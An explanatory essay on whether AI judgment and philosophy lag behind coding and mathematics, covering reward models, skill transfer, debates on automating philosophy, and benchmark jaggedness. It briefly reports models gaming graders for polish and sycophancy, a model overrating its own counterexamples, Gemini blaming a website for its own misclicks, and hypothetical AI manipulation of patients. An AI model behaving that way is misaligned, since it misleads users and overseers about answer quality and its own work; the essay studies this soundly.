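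When no program can check an answer, developers usually ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The reward model can score as many attempts as the developers like, so feedback on judgment is plentiful. But that feedback reflects how good the advice looks to people who never see how it turns out.

Suppose graders compare pairs of memos about a ceasefire, where one memo is sounder and the other is better written. If they pick the sounder one 40% of the time, 600 of every 1,000 comparisons push the model towards polish, and a million comparisons would only strengthen that push. Random errors average out over many cases, but a bias that graders share doesn't, so a lot of biased feedback can be worse than a little noisy feedback.

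*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) observes that models trained on open-ended writing without a reliable check tend to produce fluent but poor text. Dai fears that AI will slow progress in philosophy and strategy in absolute terms, because it gets better at convincing people than at being right. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is an early sign of this.

Li, Pang and Yu (2026) show in *RLVR Training of LLMs Does Not Improve Thinking Ability for General QA* how a model can raise its score without thinking better. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the automatic checking described above.) They trained a small model on general questions, with a reward model as the grader. The model writes out its thinking before it answers, so they could pair the trained model's thinking with the untrained model's answering, and the reverse. Training raised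 the reward by 0.0340. The trained model's thinking raised it by 0.0007 when the untrained model answered, while the trained model's answering raised it by 0.0306 when the untrained model did the thinking. The model had mostly learned to write answers that the grader scored highly. In mathematics, by contrast, the trained model's thinking alone raised accuracy from 55.0% to 62.6%.

The effect isn't universal. In a different small model, the new thinking alone raised the reward by 11%, compared with 16% for the new answering. As a partial remedy, Li and colleagues trained only the thinking at first, so that the model couldn't earn reward by improving its presentation. They report that this improved both the thinking and the final answers. But the grader was still a reward model, so the remedy wouldn't correct any bias in its scoring.

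### Who pays for prudence

Developers also have stronger incentives to improve coding than judgment. They can sell better coding tools to every software company and use them to build the next model, while an AI that advises customers against their plans is harder to sell. Reed describes an industry that once pursued general intelligence and has converged on coding and AI research. Dai expects companies to work on operational strategy, which serves concrete tasks, and to neglect grand strategy, which includes asking whether those tasks are worth doing.

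Lawyers, doctors and fund managers also charge a great deal for their judgment, and a company whose model had better judgment could take some of that business. Wing's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, an investor's overview, names companies such as Mercor and Surge that have experts write marking schemes for healthcare, law and finance, then sell the schemes to AI developers. This is evidence that a market exists, but not that the training works.

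Customers also grade advice, with the same limited view of its results. A client may find out within a year whether a contract held up, but nobody can confirm that a warning prevented a war. When a government decides against an arms race, most of the benefit goes to people in other countries, who didn't pay for the advice. So the market will probably improve professional advice much sooner than grand strategy.

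### Does skill at checkable tasks carry over?

Scarce feedback would matter much less if practice on checkable problems made models better at everything else. A model that has learned to look for errors in a proof might also look for them in a plan.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 20 models that had improved at mathematics and found that most did not transfer those gains to other fields. They then trained the same base model on mathematics alone in two ways. Under reinforcement learning, its average on four tests, including conversational question answering and instruction-following, rose from 45.7 to 53.2. When the model imitated worked solutions from a stronger model, the average fell to 29.0 or 21.1, depending on the kind of solution. The training method made a large difference, but the reinforcement learning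 gain is weak evidence about wisdom, because about 60% of it came from a single reading-and-conversation test and all four tests had known answers.

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) examined tasks without known answers, including everyday requests and creative writing. Models trained to reason about mathematics scored 10 to 25 points below models trained to think before answering ordinary requests, with a reward model grading the answers. This comparison probably understates transfer, because several of the mathematics models had learned by imitation, which did so badly in Huan and colleagues' experiment. A fairer comparison held the training fixed and varied only whether the model thought first. Thinking added 3 to 7 points on chat benchmarks, so reasoning helps with open-ended requests when developers reward it there.

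In the best-controlled test, Yin and colleagues gave one small base model 5,000 prompts at a time and varied only the kind of prompt and reward. MATH500 is a set of mathematics problems, while AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judging model prefers the tested model's answers to a reference model's.

| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
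| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects, answers checked by a model | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Some skill clearly carried over from mathematics to chat. Training on mathematics with automatic checks produced nearly half of the AlpacaEval gain that chat training did, and a larger share of the Arena-Hard gain. But the gains levelled off, since a model trained on 46 times as many checkable prompts scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval. A second judging model gave lower scores throughout but ranked the models in the same order.

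The most surprising result, in the last row, is that chat training improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did, though it never showed the model a correct answer. Mathematics can be checked, so the improvement was real and not just higher scores from a grader. This is the best evidence here that learned graders can teach sound reasoning as well as polish. Whether they can do the same for judgment depends on whether they detect good judgment as well as they detect good mathematics. The experiment couldn't test this, because its open-ended scores are themselves a model's preferences and its tasks required only single replies, not long plans.

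Strategy is also likely to involve problems that are both hard and unfamiliar, such as an unprecedented crisis, and this is where skills transfer least well. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) lists many reported successes in transferring skills from mathematics, code and games, but in its own artificial tasks, performance collapsed on problems that were both harder and unfamiliar.

### Written rubrics and simulated outcomes

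A rubric replaces one overall impression with a list of specific criteria. Suppose experts mark treaty advice by giving 4 points for naming everyone who could block the deal, 3 for explaining how inspectors would detect cheating, 2 for planning for a withdrawal and 1 for stating how confident the adviser is. A memo that meets only the first and third criteria earns 6 points out of 10, or a reward of 0.6. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) shows that automatic checking is a special case of a rubric, in which the only criterion is whether the answer is correct. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes one experiment in which a mixture of checkable rewards and rubrics worked better than either alone.

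Rubrics make it harder for a model to score well through style, and people also learn judgment from marks given by experienced colleagues. But a model can name an inspection method that wouldn't work and still get the 3 points, unless the grader knows enough to recognize the mistake. A rubric also can't reward a consideration its writers missed, and in a new situation that consideration may matter most. Meta's *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model* tries to improve the grader by training it on artificial judging tasks with known answers. This training could fix careless grading, but experts still wouldn't know which treaties will hold.

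Simulation goes further and supplies an outcome. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) turns tasks such as summarising and writing into a game in which the software secretly makes one player a spy and the others vote on who it is. Because the software assigned the role, it can mark every vote automatically. This makes feedback unlimited, but it directly measures whether players can spot a spy, and good writing is at most a by-product.

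A simulated negotiation or war could be closer to the real skill. In principle, ten thousand copies could each play through a two-year crisis every minute, producing 14.4 million outcomes a day. Reed doubts that this would work, because the useful information lies in real people's preferences, which nobody knows until those people act. He compares it to preparing for weeks for a twelve-hour board game and seeing his plan fail within five minutes of play. His objection is weaker for bargaining between AI agents, because the simulated opponents can be the same models that an agent will later meet. With human rivals, the model could learn the simulator's mistakes. If the simulated rivals back down too easily, for example, it will learn from millions of consistent examples that threats work.

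## Is philosophy a special kind of problem for AI?

Unlike a treaty or a war, the question of whether it is wrong to create a mind that suffers has no outcome to learn from. This makes philosophy the worst case of scarce feedback, but Wei Dai thinks the difficulty goes deeper, because people don't understand what they are doing when they do philosophy. They therefore can't be confident that the methods that make AI good at science will also make it good at philosophy.

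### Questions without a method

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how people should solve its problems. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai describes philosophy as what people do when a question confuses them or when they have no established method for answering it. Mathematicians can settle a disagreement with a proof, but philosophers exchange objections and replies, and Dai suspects that no fixed number of rounds would settle every question. Dai compares philosophy to a computer that may revise its answer at any time. It might eventually settle on the right answer, but an observer could never tell whether it had finished.

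Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is a good example. You see two boxes. A transparent one contains $1,000, and an opaque one contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A very accurate predictor has already guessed what you will do, and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected you to take that box alone. Suppose it is right 99% of the time. The average payoffs are then

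opaque box alone: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

Taking only one box pays more on average if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. But the million is already in the box or it isn't, and either way you get $1,000 more by taking both. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) presents these as seemingly valid but contradictory arguments.

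Both sides agree that people who take one box end up richer, so running the experiment a thousand times wouldn't settle the dispute. Those who would take both boxes argue that the predictor is rewarding irrationality and that nothing you do now can change what is in the box. The problem also has practical versions. A rival that can run a copy of an AI can find out whether the AI gives in to threats, and may threaten it only if it does.

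Dai's main evidence that philosophy is exceptional is that mathematics and science have formal theories of how they work, while Dai sees nothing even remotely similar for philosophy. For mathematics, axiomatic set theory is a short list of rules from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of the ordinary subject, so a machine can check a fully written-out proof line by line. For science, Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that uses every computer program that could have produced the data so far. Each program gets a weight of 2^−n, where n is its length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction in full, and Dai accepts that both theories are far from perfect.

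Dai thinks this difference in understanding explains why people progress faster in mathematics and science and are better at improving AI's abilities in those fields. An AI could therefore excel at science and still reason badly about ethics or decision theory. Its chip designs would fail if it stopped believing in quantum mechanics, but not if it decided that the interests of future people don't matter.

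Dai's 2019 account also divides philosophical reasoning into proposing arguments, evaluating them, and changing how one does both based on what one has learned. Dai thought machine learning might manage the evaluation but would struggle with the other two, because there are too few examples of good new ideas to learn from and because training data can't capture a philosopher's change of mind. The concern about proposing arguments looks weaker now that language models can produce thousands of objections, though many are bad. The concern about unrecorded changes of mind has held up better, because published papers leave out most of the dead ends.

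The claim that philosophy is exceptionally hard may also be true by definition. Physics and psychology were once parts of philosophy and became separate fields when people found reliable methods for them, so "philosophy" is partly a name for whatever questions remain. If an AI found a method for answering questions about consciousness, people might say that it had founded a new science and that philosophy had still made no progress. Philosophy's poor record is therefore weaker evidence about its future, because its successes are credited to other fields. But this doesn't help an AI that has to act on one of the remaining questions before anyone has found a method for answering it.

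### One science among others

In *Is Philosophy a Science?*, a 2025–26 lecture, the philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that philosophy differs much less from the sciences than philosophers like to think. People use "science" narrowly for fields such as physics, chemistry and biology, which rely on experiments and measurement, and broadly for any systematic, critical inquiry based on evidence. Mathematics and history are sciences only in the broad sense. Even so, historians, not physicists, are the experts on what happened at the Battle of Gettysburg.

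Williamson puts philosophy in the same group. Philosophical evidence includes logical proofs, everyday knowledge and hypothetical cases, which philosophers use much as physicists use thought experiments. He thinks philosophers despair of progress because they compare their work with an imaginary science that keeps discovering laws without exceptions. Biologists mostly make progress by building better simplified models. Philosophers can do this too, as when they study uncertainty by imagining a fair lottery in which every buyer knows the number of tickets.

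*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) applies Williamson's view to AI, though his lecture isn't about automation. If philosophy's methods overlap heavily with those of other sciences, an AI that can do the others should be able to do philosophy too. And if philosophy advances through small contributions from thousands of people rather than through rare visionaries, thousands of copies of an AI could work on its subproblems at once. The post still concludes, without much confidence, that Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson.

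Dai responded to the post by asking why, if philosophy is just another science, people understand it so much less well than mathematics or physics. A possible answer comes from Filosofisk supplement's *An Interview with Timothy Williamson*, in which Williamson calls philosophy a very old science that is still very immature, and compares it to theoretical rather than experimental physics. In *What Philosophy Is*, he also points out that mathematics has no generally accepted definition either. Mathematicians proved theorems for more than two thousand years before anyone wrote down the axioms of set theory, so a field can make progress without a formal theory of itself. Ruthenis, however, considers the lack of workable definitions the main obstacle to automating philosophy.

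Another critic found that most of Williamson's claims, as summarised in this debate, sound just as plausible with "religion" in place of "philosophy". That is unfair to Williamson, who defends his claims by going through the supposed differences between philosophy and science one at a time. The critic's better point is that people expect AI to automate mathematics and science because mistakes there have visible consequences, and calling philosophy a science doesn't give its mistakes visible consequences.

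Williamson could be right and philosophy could still lag. The sciences differ enormously in how easily anyone can check their results. A program can check a proof but not an account of what caused the First World War. If AI became superb at mathematics but stayed mediocre at history, that wouldn't mean history was a unique kind of inquiry. Philosophy could lag for the same ordinary reasons. Dai's practical worry requires only that AI improve more slowly at philosophy than at technical work, and it matters little whether other subjects are slow too.

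### Philosophy as clarification

Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that philosophers should clear up confusions in language instead of building theories. If he was right, AI may already be close to the best human philosophers. Suppose two sisters argue about whether their brother stole from their mother by using her bank card. A language model can point out that one sister calls it stealing because he didn't have permission, while the other doesn't because their mother wouldn't have minded. The sisters may then find that they agree about what happened. Models are good at this, and developers have strong commercial reasons to make them better at it, because customers constantly use them to criticise and clarify their writing.

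The sisters still have to decide what to do about their brother, and clarification won't always settle that. Newcomb's problem is clear, yet people who fully understand it still disagree about it. So a model could be excellent at Wittgenstein's kind of philosophy but unreliable on the questions Dai cares about.

People can't choose between these conceptions of philosophy without doing some philosophy. The disagreement also affects training, because developers need someone to judge which answers are good. An admirer of Jacques Derrida and an admirer of formal logic might each deny that the other's favourite answer was philosophy. A model that learned from only one person's judgments would seem competent to that person and hopeless to the other.

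### Is an argument easier to check than to produce?

Developers wouldn't need a formal theory of philosophy if people could reliably recognise good philosophy when AI produced it. In many fields, checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can check that 89 × 97 is correct. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest post for Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog thinks philosophy is similar. Many people can tell that Derek Parfit was an outstanding moral philosopher, though very few could have written his books.

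Chess is a counterexample to the general rule that checking an answer is easier than finding it. Suppose each player always has 30 legal moves. Looking three moves ahead for each side then involves 30^6, or 729 million, possible sequences. To find the best move, you have to compare the positions that all 30 of your moves lead to. Checking someone else's claim that a move is best requires the same comparison, because the claim is partly about the other 29 moves. Computer scientists have shown that for chess on boards of any size, finding the best move and checking it belong to the same class of extremely hard problems.

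Philosophical argument might have the same structure. A good argument has a good reply to every objection, including objections to those replies. Checking it completely would mean exploring the whole tree of possible debate, which a philosopher would also have to do to find it. This is close to Dai's suspicion that no fixed number of rounds can settle every question.

A sensible reply to the chess comparison is that useful knowledge usually comes with an explanation, and people can check an explanation much faster than they can discover it. If the only reason to believe a move is best is that someone tried all the others, nobody has learned anything they could use in another game. A critic of the comparison asked for any example of useful existing knowledge that people can't now verify far more easily than they first acquired it. This is a good challenge, but it concerns knowledge that humans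 already understand, so it doesn't establish that a new argument from an AI will come with an explanation humans can follow.

Both sides are right about different kinds of checking. Checking a particular objection is often easy, but checking that an argument has no serious objections may be as hard as chess. For example, philosophers once widely accepted that knowledge is justified true belief. Suppose you look at a clock that shows three o'clock, and it is three o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Your belief is true and you had a good reason for it, but most philosophers would say you didn't know the time. Anyone can check this counterexample in a minute, and it is enough to refute the definition. No such quick check could establish that a new definition is correct, because there may be a counterexample that nobody has imagined yet.

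AI training could make good use of the easy kind of checking, since a model that learned to find and avoid known mistakes would be a better philosopher than one that didn't. It is harder to know what happens once AIs surpass the people who grade them. Bentham's Bulldog suggests having each generation of AIs grade the next, but on a Forethought podcast Fin Moorhouse doubted that such a scheme works as well as it would need to.

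### Extending human concepts

Carlsmith focuses on a narrower task for philosophy, deciding how existing concepts apply to unfamiliar cases. The stopped clock is such a case for the concept of knowledge. Philosophers usually go back and forth between a general principle and their intuitions about particular cases, revising whichever seems weaker, until the two fit together. Sometimes the result changes how people live, as when someone who thought eating meat was fine reasons their way to believing it is wrong.

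Machine learning researchers face a similar problem when a model meets inputs unlike those it trained on. Training teaches the model what to do in familiar cases but leaves open how to extend this to new ones. Advanced AI will create many new cases, and Carlsmith doubts that they all have objectively correct answers. For example, there may be no single right way to extend existing moral practice to medical experiments on pigs. People may still care a great deal that AI extends their concepts as they would on reflection, which is why he calls the skill "human-like philosophy" rather than just good philosophy.

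His main example is manipulation. People already disagree about whether emotional rhetoric is manipulative, though everyone agrees that brainwashing is. A medical AI might talk to a patient who is refusing a life-saving drug and predict that she will keep refusing if it shows her the statistics, but will accept if it tells her about a woman her age who recovered. Both the statistics and the story are true. A human doctor would be guessing about their effects, while the AI knows that its choice of words decides what she does. The ordinary concept of manipulation developed among people who could rarely predict each other so well, so it gives the AI little guidance.

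The AI may not be able to solve this by asking the patient. She will say that telling the story is fine if the AI explains the dilemma one way, and object if it explains it another way, so asking her raises the same problem again. Carlsmith thinks it could be an existential catastrophe if AIs systematically manipulated humanity because of such mistakes.

If human-like philosophy depends on contingent human habits, then teaching it to AI would be more like raising a child in a culture than like teaching mathematics. Skill in mathematics might not carry over, since a brilliant alien mathematician might have a very different idea of manipulation. But language models learn from an enormous record of people applying words such as "manipulative", "honest" and "fair", and disagreeing about how to apply them. Although the record doesn't cover new cases, a model trained on it starts much closer to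 human practice than the alien does.

Carlsmith expects the capability to arrive by default because a superintelligence would, by definition, be better than humans at working out what humans would endorse. This is hard to deny, but it doesn't help much in judging whether there will be a lag, because it assumes an AI that already surpasses people at everything. Dai responded by asking about AIs that are better than people in most areas but still behind in philosophy, perhaps when it is too late to stop. Carlsmith's argument doesn't rule out such a period, and he accepts that getting the capability earlier might be important.

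### The argument from evolution

Bentham's Bulldog gives a different reason to expect AI to become good at philosophy. Natural selection favored survival and reproduction, not skill at solving Newcomb's problem, and philosophical ability emerged as a by-product of general intelligence. Developers can aim at philosophical ability much more directly than evolution did, so they should eventually be able to produce more of it.

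The argument depends on humans having philosophical knowledge. Bentham's Bulldog points out that people know many things they can't verify directly, such as that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago with false signs of age. Philosophers have also learned that some once-respectable theories are false, such as logical positivism, which held roughly that only logical truths and statements that observation can test are meaningful. These examples show that people can know some things they can't test, but not that they know the answers to the hardest and most disputed questions, where a lag would matter.

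Aiming directly at philosophical skill is also difficult because developers need a way to measure it, which evolution did not. Training on a bad measure can produce a model that only sounds like a philosopher. If philosophical ability really does come with general intelligence, developers may do better to let it emerge than to reward a poor imitation of it.

Another worry is that AI lacks some human faculty. For example, a system that has never felt pain might not understand why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog replies that models trained on human writing pick up many human intuitions, and that current models agree that pointless intense pain is bad. Another reply is that if understanding requires consciousness, people could try to build conscious AIs to do the moral reasoning. The first reply seems good enough for advice on ordinary moral questions. The second would require developers to know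 which machines are conscious, which is one of the questions they would want the AI to answer.

Bentham's Bulldog gives odds of perhaps 60% that an AI could, in principle, answer the major questions of morality correctly. The estimate doesn't cover when such an AI might arrive, so it provides no evidence about whether this ability will lag behind narrow technical ones. Bentham's Bulldog is more confident that AIs will get closer to the right answers than humans do, even if they never fully reach them.

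The remaining 40% reflects real doubts. Careful reasoning may only make a person's beliefs consistent with each other, and someone who starts from bad intuitions can end up consistent and wrong. Two superb philosophers, one a Kantian and the other a utilitarian, might keep improving forever and still not agree. Bentham's Bulldog says it isn't obvious whether a general superintelligence would be exceptionally good at philosophy. If it were, progress could be quick because, as Dai has also suggested, philosophy rarely has to wait for experiments.

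### How well models do philosophy

Bentham's Bulldog has the impression that models in 2026 answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but worse than PhD students. To measure this, researchers have to grade something experts can agree on, and they have mostly graded arguments instead of conclusions.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains 951 critiques of 442 short positions on subjects including ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Models wrote 478 of the critiques. Six people gave 1,458 ratings, of which Cooper gave 946. They scored each critique from 0 to 1 on criteria including whether it attacked something central, how well the attack succeeded and whether its claims were correct. Except in some early ratings, they didn't see who had written a critique, but they could often tell when a model had. Language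 models then rated the same critiques, and the researchers measured how far the models' ratings differed from the human ones.

According to a common view, facts alone can't establish what anyone ought to do. One attempted refutation has two premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique mistakenly objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". That premise only reports what she believes, just as reporting that someone believes the earth is flat doesn't claim that it is. A better critique targets the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do.

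Three experts gave the first critique 0, 0 and 0.1 for strength. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave it 0.9 for strength and full marks for correctness. This was one of the model's largest errors, but Cooper and colleagues describe it as typical in that the model reached a wrong conclusion without thinking much. Giving models worked examples in the prompt made them reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes.

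One measure compares how a model and a human rank two critiques of the same position. If the model orders them differently from the human, its penalty is the difference between the human's scores. The penalty is 1 for swapping critiques that the human rated 0 and 1, but only 0.05 for swapping critiques rated 0.30 and 0.35. On these tests, more capable models generally did better, which supports the view that philosophical skill comes with general progress. But reasoning at length before answering didn't usually improve models' results, although it had brought rapid gains in mathematics and coding.

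Neither result is firm. Model-written critiques in the collection are weak more often than others, and the long critiques that the researchers wrote are almost always strong, so a model could score well partly by recognising style. The results also come from the models of 2025, when training for long reasoning was still fairly new.

In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) tested how well models produce philosophy as well as how well they judge it. In the game, which philosophy students sometimes play, one player defines a concept, another finds a counterexample, and the first repairs the definition. Drucker, an academic philosopher, wrote simple starting definitions for 20 concepts, including "friend", "sandwich" and "to lie". In the main test, copies of Claude Opus 4.5 supplied all the counterexamples and repairs. It was Anthropic's most capable model at the time but is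 no longer a current one.

Drucker, Mahowald and three graduate students, all with philosophical training, judged 60 of the counterexamples. They knew that a model had written all of them, but not which round each came from. On average, they accepted 32% as valid. Opus 4.5 judged the same counterexamples and accepted 60%.

Everyone accepted this counterexample to the definition of a game as an activity that people do for fun: a stressed professional poker player may not be having fun, but poker is still a game. A later counterexample described children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five people denied that this was a game, while Opus insisted that it was and appealed to the authority of developmental psychologists and game theorists.

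Five people judging 60 counterexamples make 300 individual verdicts. The totals that Drucker and Mahowald report are enough to work out how these compare with the model's verdicts:

| | Person accepted | Person rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 accepted | 84 | 96 |
| Opus 4.5 rejected | 12 | 108 |

When Opus judged its own counterexamples, people agreed with 90% of its rejections but only 47% of its acceptances, so it accepted far too many. If a model were trained on its own judgments of philosophy, a grader like this would reward many counterexamples that trained philosophers reject, and the model would learn to produce more of them.

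People also disagreed with each other, with any two giving the same verdict on 57% to 78% of the counterexamples. Opus agreed with individual people about as often, on 57% to 72%. The model can therefore distinguish better counterexamples from worse ones to some extent, and its main fault is judging them too leniently. A user could miss this fault because Opus almost always quoted the exact clause it was attacking and gave formal reasons, while the people wrote things like "classic!" and often admitted to being unsure.

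Repeating the process didn't help much. In a longer version of the test, three older or weaker models took turns at random for 50 rounds. Definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average, but their accuracy stopped improving after the second round. The share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% to 9%. Both percentages are probably too high, because Opus was the judge and people accept only about half as many counterexamples as Opus does. Letting the models see all earlier attempts made no clear difference.

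Some of this decline was inevitable, because good counterexamples become harder to find as a definition improves. Wittgenstein gave "game" as an example of a word that no single definition fits, so his followers would expect the repairs never to end. Drucker and Mahowald also didn't ask human philosophers to play 50 quick rounds under the same conditions. People have improved their analyses of concepts such as causation over decades, but nobody knows how well they would do in an afternoon.

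## Does uneven performance across tasks show a separate skill of judgment?

A model that solves research-level mathematics but accepts bad counterexamples to the definition of a game seems to lack something other than intelligence. People who follow AI have collected many such contrasts and call the pattern the jagged frontier, the uneven boundary between tasks AI does well and tasks that seem about as hard but that it does badly. If judgment is a separate skill that models acquire late, they should do badly mainly on tasks that need judgment.

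### The consultants

The term comes from a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They randomly assigned 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to prompt it.

About half of the consultants got 18 small tasks that were inside the frontier. The tasks involved inventing a new shoe, and included proposing ideas, dividing customers into groups and writing marketing copy. Consultants with AI finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% better.

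The other consultants had a task outside the frontier, which was to recommend which of a company's brands its chief executive should invest in. They had notes from interviews with people at the company and a spreadsheet of financial figures. Careful reading of the interviews led to a different answer from the one the figures suggested, though the figures seemed sufficient on their own. About 84% of the consultants without AI got it right, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it, an average drop of 19 percentage points.

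Weighing a few interview remarks against a spreadsheet is a fair example of practical judgment. But the researchers chose this task because GPT-4 got it wrong, so the result can't establish that judgment tasks are usually outside the frontier. The drop also reflects both the model's bad analysis and the consultants' willingness to believe it. And because the experiment used GPT-4, an older model, it can't show whether a current model would choose the right brand.

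### Jagged intelligence

Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who helped found OpenAI, prefers the phrase "jagged intelligence" and attributes the pattern to how developers train models. Karpathy (2025) writes in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that abilities improve sharply around subjects where automatic checks make reinforcement learning possible. As a result, the same model can seem like a genius in one conversation and a confused schoolchild in the next. On this account, judgment would be one of many weak spots, because many other abilities are also hard to check automatically.

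The policy researcher Helen Toner expects the unevenness to last. Her first reason, in the October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, is that results are hard to check in fields such as business strategy. Her other reasons have little to do with judgment. In some work an adversary is trying to trick the model, some requires handling equipment, and some depends on information that nobody can easily paste into a model. For example, a colleague of hers manages university grants, which requires knowing which guidance is out of date and whom to phone when a website doesn't work. A very wise person would also do badly at that job in their first week, so failing at it isn't a sign of poor judgment.

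People also interpret the same uneven results differently. Coey (2026) observes in *On Jaggedness* that some people evaluate AI by its best performances and others by its worst, and that this choice tends to correlate with their general opinion of AI. Two people can agree on every score and still disagree about how capable the model is, because one remembers the theorem and the other remembers the bad counterexample.

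### The technical side in late 2026

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best model solved about 5% of them when the set came out in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, then solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved. Epoch AI said the set could no longer distinguish between leading models.

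ARC-AGI-3 puts a player in unfamiliar games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September under the foundation's standard conditions. The best score when the benchmark came out in March was about 0.5%.

Longer work is harder to measure. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, times skilled people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to models. For each model, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses one half. Suppose a model succeeds at half of all four-hour tasks, and each doubling of length lowers the logarithm of its odds by 0.7. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter, so the chance of success is

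1 / (1 + e^(−1.4)) ≈ 80%

The same model therefore has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. These figures don't measure how long the model runs, and they don't apply to every kind of work.

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated time horizons of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though it later cut its figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The main problem is a shortage of long tasks, since only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January suite would take a person eight hours or longer.

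The trend in AI time horizons is more trustworthy than the individual figures. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But even a reliable doubling time doesn't mean that progress comes in equal steps. Fithian (2026) estimates in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes it hard to compare growth in technical skill with growth in anything else.

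METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relying on a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that models did worse when a task needed judgment than they did at coding.

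AI may do worse at real work than on any of these tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google released about how their own staff use AI. He argues that the length of task models could complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. He thinks the difference arises because benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, which can be marked mechanically. This would produce a gap between benchmarks and office work even if AI's judgment were no weaker than its coding, because real tasks also involve missing files, vague instructions and colleagues who don't reply.

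### Are the weak spots failures of judgment?

Most of the famous examples of jaggedness are failures of something other than judgment. Toner's first example is a failure of perception: leading models from 2024 answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly, but couldn't reliably say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Models also used to miscount the letters in "strawberry", mainly because they receive text in chunks instead of single letters. Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consultant experiment, says in Sana Labs' *Ethan Mollick* that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, fixed the weaknesses in both letter counting and olympiad mathematics within a year.

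In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure such changes. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide the result by the human standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores vary. Their example uses a mathematics competition and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

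| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 above average | 1.02 below average | 3.01 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 above average | 0.47 above average | 1.82 |

Morris and colleagues' jaggedness index is the standard deviation of a model's results across tasks. With only two tasks, the index is half the gap between the results, and it fell from 1.50 to 0.91 in one generation. They offer this as an illustration of the method and don't claim that two tasks can describe a whole model. But in this example, the model's weaker subject quickly gained on its stronger one, which also improved.

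The ARC-AGI-3 result is an even clearer case of a weakness that wasn't about judgment. Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions and, on the same day, 99.9% with different software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context during a long game. The model was the same in both tests, so most of its failures under standard conditions depended on how the software handled the model's memory.

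A few of the examples do involve judgment. In an online experiment called AI Village, Google's Gemini tried to sell T-shirts and reported that the shop's website was full of bugs. With one exception, the problem was that Gemini was clicking in the wrong places. The misclicks were an interface problem, but blaming the website showed poor metacognition, because a person who found every button broken would soon suspect their own mouse. In another experiment, Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop. When a customer offered $100 for drinks that cost $15, Claude said it would think about it. Claude also sold metal cubes at a loss because it didn't realise that it needed to take the simple step of looking up what they cost.

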